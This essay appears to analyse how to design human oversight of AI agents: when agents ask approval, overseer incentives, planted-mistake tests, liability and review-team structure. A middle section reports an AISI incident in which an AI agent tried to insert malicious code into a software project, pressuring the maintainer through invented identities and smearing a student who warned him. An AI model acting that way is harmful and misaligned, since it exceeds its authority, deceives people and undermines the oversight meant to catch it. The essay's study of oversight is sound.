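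A principal can require the AI agent to obey every stop from an authorised person, whatever the agent concludes about that person's motives. The principal can separately decide which actions need approval. If the approvals prove worthless, the principal can stop requiring them or replace the overseer. The agent can report that an overseer approved 400 requests in an hour, but it shouldn't act on its own conclusions about that person.

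Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The parents can keep the switch themselves, so the car can obey every stop command and doesn't need permission to ignore people it considers incompetent.

Microsoft has published a similar position in a draft code of conduct, which requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code will guide how the company develops its models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects the draft to growing concern in the industry about control of future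 AI. A duty to accept shutdown doesn't settle how often a model must ask for approval, so a company could insist on the duty and still remove approval prompts that nobody reads. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so we don't know how well its models would follow it.

A person can stop an AI agent only if they are watching, and stopping it is too late if it has already sent the money or deleted the only copy of a file. The agent should therefore ask before taking irreversible actions like these. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions AI agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask 8 times in 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to read each request properly. But an AI model made these estimates from limited context, and the rule works only if something reliably recognises which actions are irreversible.

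### A change that a maintainer refused

In July 2026 a human reviewer helped stop an AI agent from doing real damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise. It had given the AI agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters to test what the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

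In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The change needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The agent used several invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change anyway. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student had examined the code and warned the maintainer. The agent then used a false identity to try to discredit the student.

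AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Its staff weren't watching the runs as they happened. They discovered the problem when a general security alert picked up unusual traffic, and they stopped everything within an hour.

The maintainer was in a better position than the testers who missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands. The maintainer had reason to be suspicious because the request came from strangers, whereas the testers were dealing with an assistant whose last 50 requests had been harmless. A maintainer also has to deal with the consequences of whatever goes into the project. Nobody had consulted the student, so he gained nothing from being consulted. The AI agent couldn't skip the approval because the project required it and the agent didn't control the project.

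This is one case, and AISI warns that in several of the incidents the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had been busy or the student hadn't looked, the false identities might have worked.

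## How can overseers be made to care about outcomes?

An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives the best evidence that better incentives can change both what overseers report and the harm they are supposed to prevent. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose, paid and checked factories' pollution auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

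Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. Under the old system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their licence for filing false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and measuring everything properly at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

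Engineers from independent colleges repeated the measurements at a sample of these factories. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of factories above the legal limit and 73 per cent just under it. The engineers found 59 per cent above the limit and 19 per cent just under it. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

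The experiment put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

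False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new one. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of this reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its power for a small violation, but it usually did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The average drop also depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when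 Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, and each might have failed alone. Auditors could have taken the higher pay without doing more work. Repeat measurements would have done little if factories could still pick auditors with a reputation for leniency. Some separate evidence supports the bonus, since reported pollution at factories under the new system jumped just as the bonus began, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random.

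A central pool needs someone honest to run it. In Gujarat, the researchers themselves assigned the auditors and paid them from money raised for the study. They warn that in a longer-running system the engineers might collude with the auditors. A permanent pool would face the same pressure that led some FAA managers to side with Boeing against their own specialists.

The method also works only if the engineers can find out within days whether an auditor was right, which they can't do when accidents are rare. If an AI agent causes a disaster once in 100,000 tasks, an overseer who approves 10,000 tasks a year without looking still has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the year with no disaster.

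### Planting mistakes

An employer can get around the shortage of real mistakes by planting some. Yin and colleagues' proof that accuracy pay becomes unaffordable as AI improves leaves this option open, and a return to the AI agent that pays suppliers shows why it helps. There, the company needed a bonus of $5,000 per correct result to justify $20 of extra effort. Suppose it instead plants mistakes in 5 per cent of the payments it sends for review and pays only for catching those. Careful review catches half of all mistakes and a glance catches a tenth, so careful review finds

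0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.02

more planted mistakes per payment. A bonus of $1,000 per catch covers the extra effort, and the company pays it on only 2.5 per cent of payments, an average of $25 each. That figure stays the same however rarely the AI agent errs.

However, the overseer could earn more by rejecting everything, which would catch every planted mistake and bring in $50 per payment for no effort. To make this unprofitable, the company would have to charge the overseer about $55 for each sound payment they reject. Planted mistakes also can't make a pointless check worthwhile. If only 1 per cent of payments are wrong, this company's check still costs more than it saves.

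For years, airports have used a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether it was planted. The European Union requires extra training for those who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

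*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport. It compared their scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items. The planted-image scores helped predict who would catch them. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 per cent higher for a screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images.

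However, a fair score takes many tests. Each screener had to see about 100 planted images before the airport could roughly sort screeners into stronger and weaker groups, and close to 200 before a score was reliable enough to affect someone's job. As average scores rose above 90 per cent, the differences between screeners shrank and the number of images needed for a score that reliable rose to 324, more than most screeners saw in half a year.

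The airport also couldn't tell from its data how often screeners raised false alarms. The system counted rejected bags, but screeners reject many bags for good reasons, such as too much liquid. An airport that pays only for catches therefore can't tell a vigilant screener from one who rejects bags too readily. It could find out by showing screeners prepared images of whole bags, some of them harmless.

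### Attention as well as incentives

Planted cases can improve detection even without rewards, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent as the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people are less willing to say they have found a target when targets are rare, so false alarms fall too.

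Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare real targets when the researchers mixed in extra ones and pointed them out afterwards. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, the students improved mainly at finding whichever one the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed they had started looking at shapes that resembled it. Testing overseers only with planted guns may therefore make them better at finding guns but not explosives.

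Harder tasks may bring more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried seven remedies for missed targets. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Planted cases may not beat simpler methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

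These results make it harder to tell why a scheme with planted cases and bonuses works. If overseers catch more mistakes, the bonus may have made them care, or the planted cases may have made them expect mistakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward alone reduces misses of rare targets, so both explanations are plausible. An employer can separate the two effects by planting the same cases for everyone and paying only some overseers for the mistakes they catch.

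### Asking only when the AI is unsure

Some checks would not be worth having even if the overseer were perfectly motivated. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested when to consult a person at all. Online participants judged whether factual statements were true, with or without a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $20.

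| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People, with AI advice | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its advice | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its advice | 74.9% |

In the best arrangement, people decided only when the AI put the chance that a statement was true between 33 and 69 per cent. This was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than letting people decide everything with AI advice, and it took less than half as much of their time. People added the most on statements the AI rated at 50 per cent, where they were right about 62 per cent of the time.

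When the AI was confident, people made the results worse because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. People also spent less time on statements when the AI was confident, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts, but the resulting loss was too small to justify hiding the AI's advice.

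Better AI leaves less for people to do. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that can search the web, the predicted share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent. The predicted gain over letting the AI decide everything falls from 2.3 to 0.4 percentage points. If people still decided every statement with Sol's advice, their predicted accuracy would be 83 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent for Sol alone.

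The experiment paid people for being right, not for being consulted, so it doesn't show how they would have set the rule for asking. A team that charged per statement would lose more than half its income under the best arrangement with GPT-4o and about 86 per cent with Sol. That would give the team a financial reason to argue that the AI's confidence can't be trusted.

Selective consultation keeps an AI's confident mistakes away from anyone who might notice them. The method needs an AI whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, and these can become less accurate when the work changes. A principal can guard against this by having someone check a random sample of the confident cases. The experiment also treated all mistakes as equally bad, so its cut-offs don't suit actions that could do enormous damage.

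### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Holding overseers personally liable is a poor way to make them careful about rare disasters. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per task of causing a $10 million accident, an expected loss of $100. If careful review again catches half of such mistakes and a glance a tenth, careful review prevents $40 more in expected losses than a glance. But an overseer who owns $200,000 can't lose more than that, so careful review saves them only

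0.4 × $200,000 ÷ 100,000 = $0.80

per task, far less than the $20 of extra effort. The threat of ruin may still frighten them into refusing sound actions or turning down the job.

If the firm is liable instead, it bears the full $100 and has good reason to pay $20 for careful review. It also pays for each consultation, so it has a reason to drop those that aren't worth having. But the overseer no longer risks their savings, so being consulted becomes more attractive, and they have even less reason to review carefully unless the firm measures and rewards good reviews. Courts would also have to refuse to give the firm credit for a signature alone, or it would still want signatures to protect itself. A firm that a large accident would bankrupt has the same problem as the overseer, because it can't lose more than it owns.

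A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions. For example, an employer could promise not to punish overseers for overrides if they wrote down their reasons at the time. This would help overseers who already have doubts act on them. But it would not reward anyone for finding problems, and by removing the risk it would make the role more attractive to people who only want the fee. If it covered overrides but not approvals, it would also encourage overseers to override the algorithm to protect themselves, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

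The main danger is that the written reason becomes a formality. Judges in Kentucky could depart from a recommendation by writing "flight risk". To make overseers do some of the work, a better safe harbour would protect both approvals and overrides, but only if the record showed that the overseer had opened the relevant files before deciding.

Insurance spreads the cost of rare accidents, which makes firms less likely to go under. On its own, it also gives a firm less reason to review actions carefully, because the insurer pays for the damage. The insurer can restore some of that reason by making the firm pay the first part of any loss, or by charging less to firms whose overseers do well on planted cases. But insurers may find it easier to count signatures than to judge the quality of reviews. A discount for having a person approve every action creates demand for consultations whether or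 not they prevent accidents. Insurers also learn slowly from claims when accidents are rare.

All of this is economic reasoning, which could be tested by an experiment that varied only the liability rule. Mock-jury studies suggest that a second reading or a disclosed error rate changes how harshly people judge a radiologist, but they can't test the reasoning itself.

### Separating the decision to ask from the fee

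Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, a review team can create more work for itself if it sets the rule for when an AI agent must ask for approval. The department waiting for the approvals would be biased toward too few reviews. The best person to set the rule is someone whose budget pays for reviews, delays and mistakes, because they lose money if the team reviews too much or too little.

That person may know less than the reviewers about what can go wrong, as FAA officials often knew less than Boeing's engineers. So the reviewers should be able to propose changes to the rule, backed by evidence that their corrections were right.

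In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux argues that the EU's AI Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective, and that overseers may have harmful incentives. He borrows from democracies, which build in ways to catch and remove bad officials rather than relying on officials to be good people. His principles include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting their time in the role, having groups decide, and letting others challenge the result.

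Laux's principles address several of the problems above. An overseer with a fixed term has less to gain from preserving an unnecessary check, but may also leave just as they become skilled. Group decisions can catch one person's mistakes or favouritism, but only if the members judge the case separately before they discuss it. Otherwise, each can leave the work to the others. The principles are untested as remedies, and they still require someone trustworthy to choose the overseers and hear the challenges.

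### A team that reviews AI agents

Nobody has tested these remedies together on people who review AI agents, so the following design is an inference from the evidence on other overseers.

Suppose a company has five full-time reviewers for AI agents that take 20,000 actions a week. The head of operations, whose budget covers reviews, delays and mistakes, sets the rule for when the agents must ask for review. Under this rule, the reviewers get about 950 actions a week: those that could do irreversible damage, those the AI is unsure about, and a random sample of the rest. Fifty planted cases bring the total to about 1,000, so each reviewer gets 40 a day and has 12 minutes for each.

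Half of the planted cases would contain a serious mistake. The other half would look alarming but be harmless, so the company could also count false alarms. Each reviewer would see five planted mistakes a week. If the airport figures carry over, the company could roughly compare reviewers after 20 weeks but should wait about 40 before basing anyone's pay on the score. It could pay a team bonus sooner, but each reviewer might then leave the careful work to the others.

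The planted mistakes should vary a lot, because reviewers who see only fake file deletions may not get better at noticing a leak of customer data. The software must block a planted action even if a reviewer approves it. The company should also keep reviewers' answers to planted cases out of its AI agents' training data, or it could train the agents on work they never did.

Reviewers would earn a salary that did not depend on the number of requests, and the company would guarantee their jobs for perhaps two years even if that number fell. They could then say that a type of request no longer needed review without losing their jobs. They would also need enough influence to get a faulty system changed, which bank supervisors consider part of "effective challenge". The company would bear the losses from any decision a reviewer made after opening the files and recording a reason.

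Someone outside the team would choose the planted cases and re-examine a random sample of approvals, as the engineers did in Gujarat. This person should not report to the managers who want the AI agents to work faster, or to the company that sells the agents. Otherwise they would be in much the same position as an auditor hired by the factory.

The company could also test whether the bonus was worth paying. Five reviewers are too few to split into groups, but the company could pay the bonus only in randomly chosen months and plant the same mix of cases every month. If the reviewers caught more mistakes in bonus months without rejecting more sound actions, the company could weigh that gain against the cost of the bonus.
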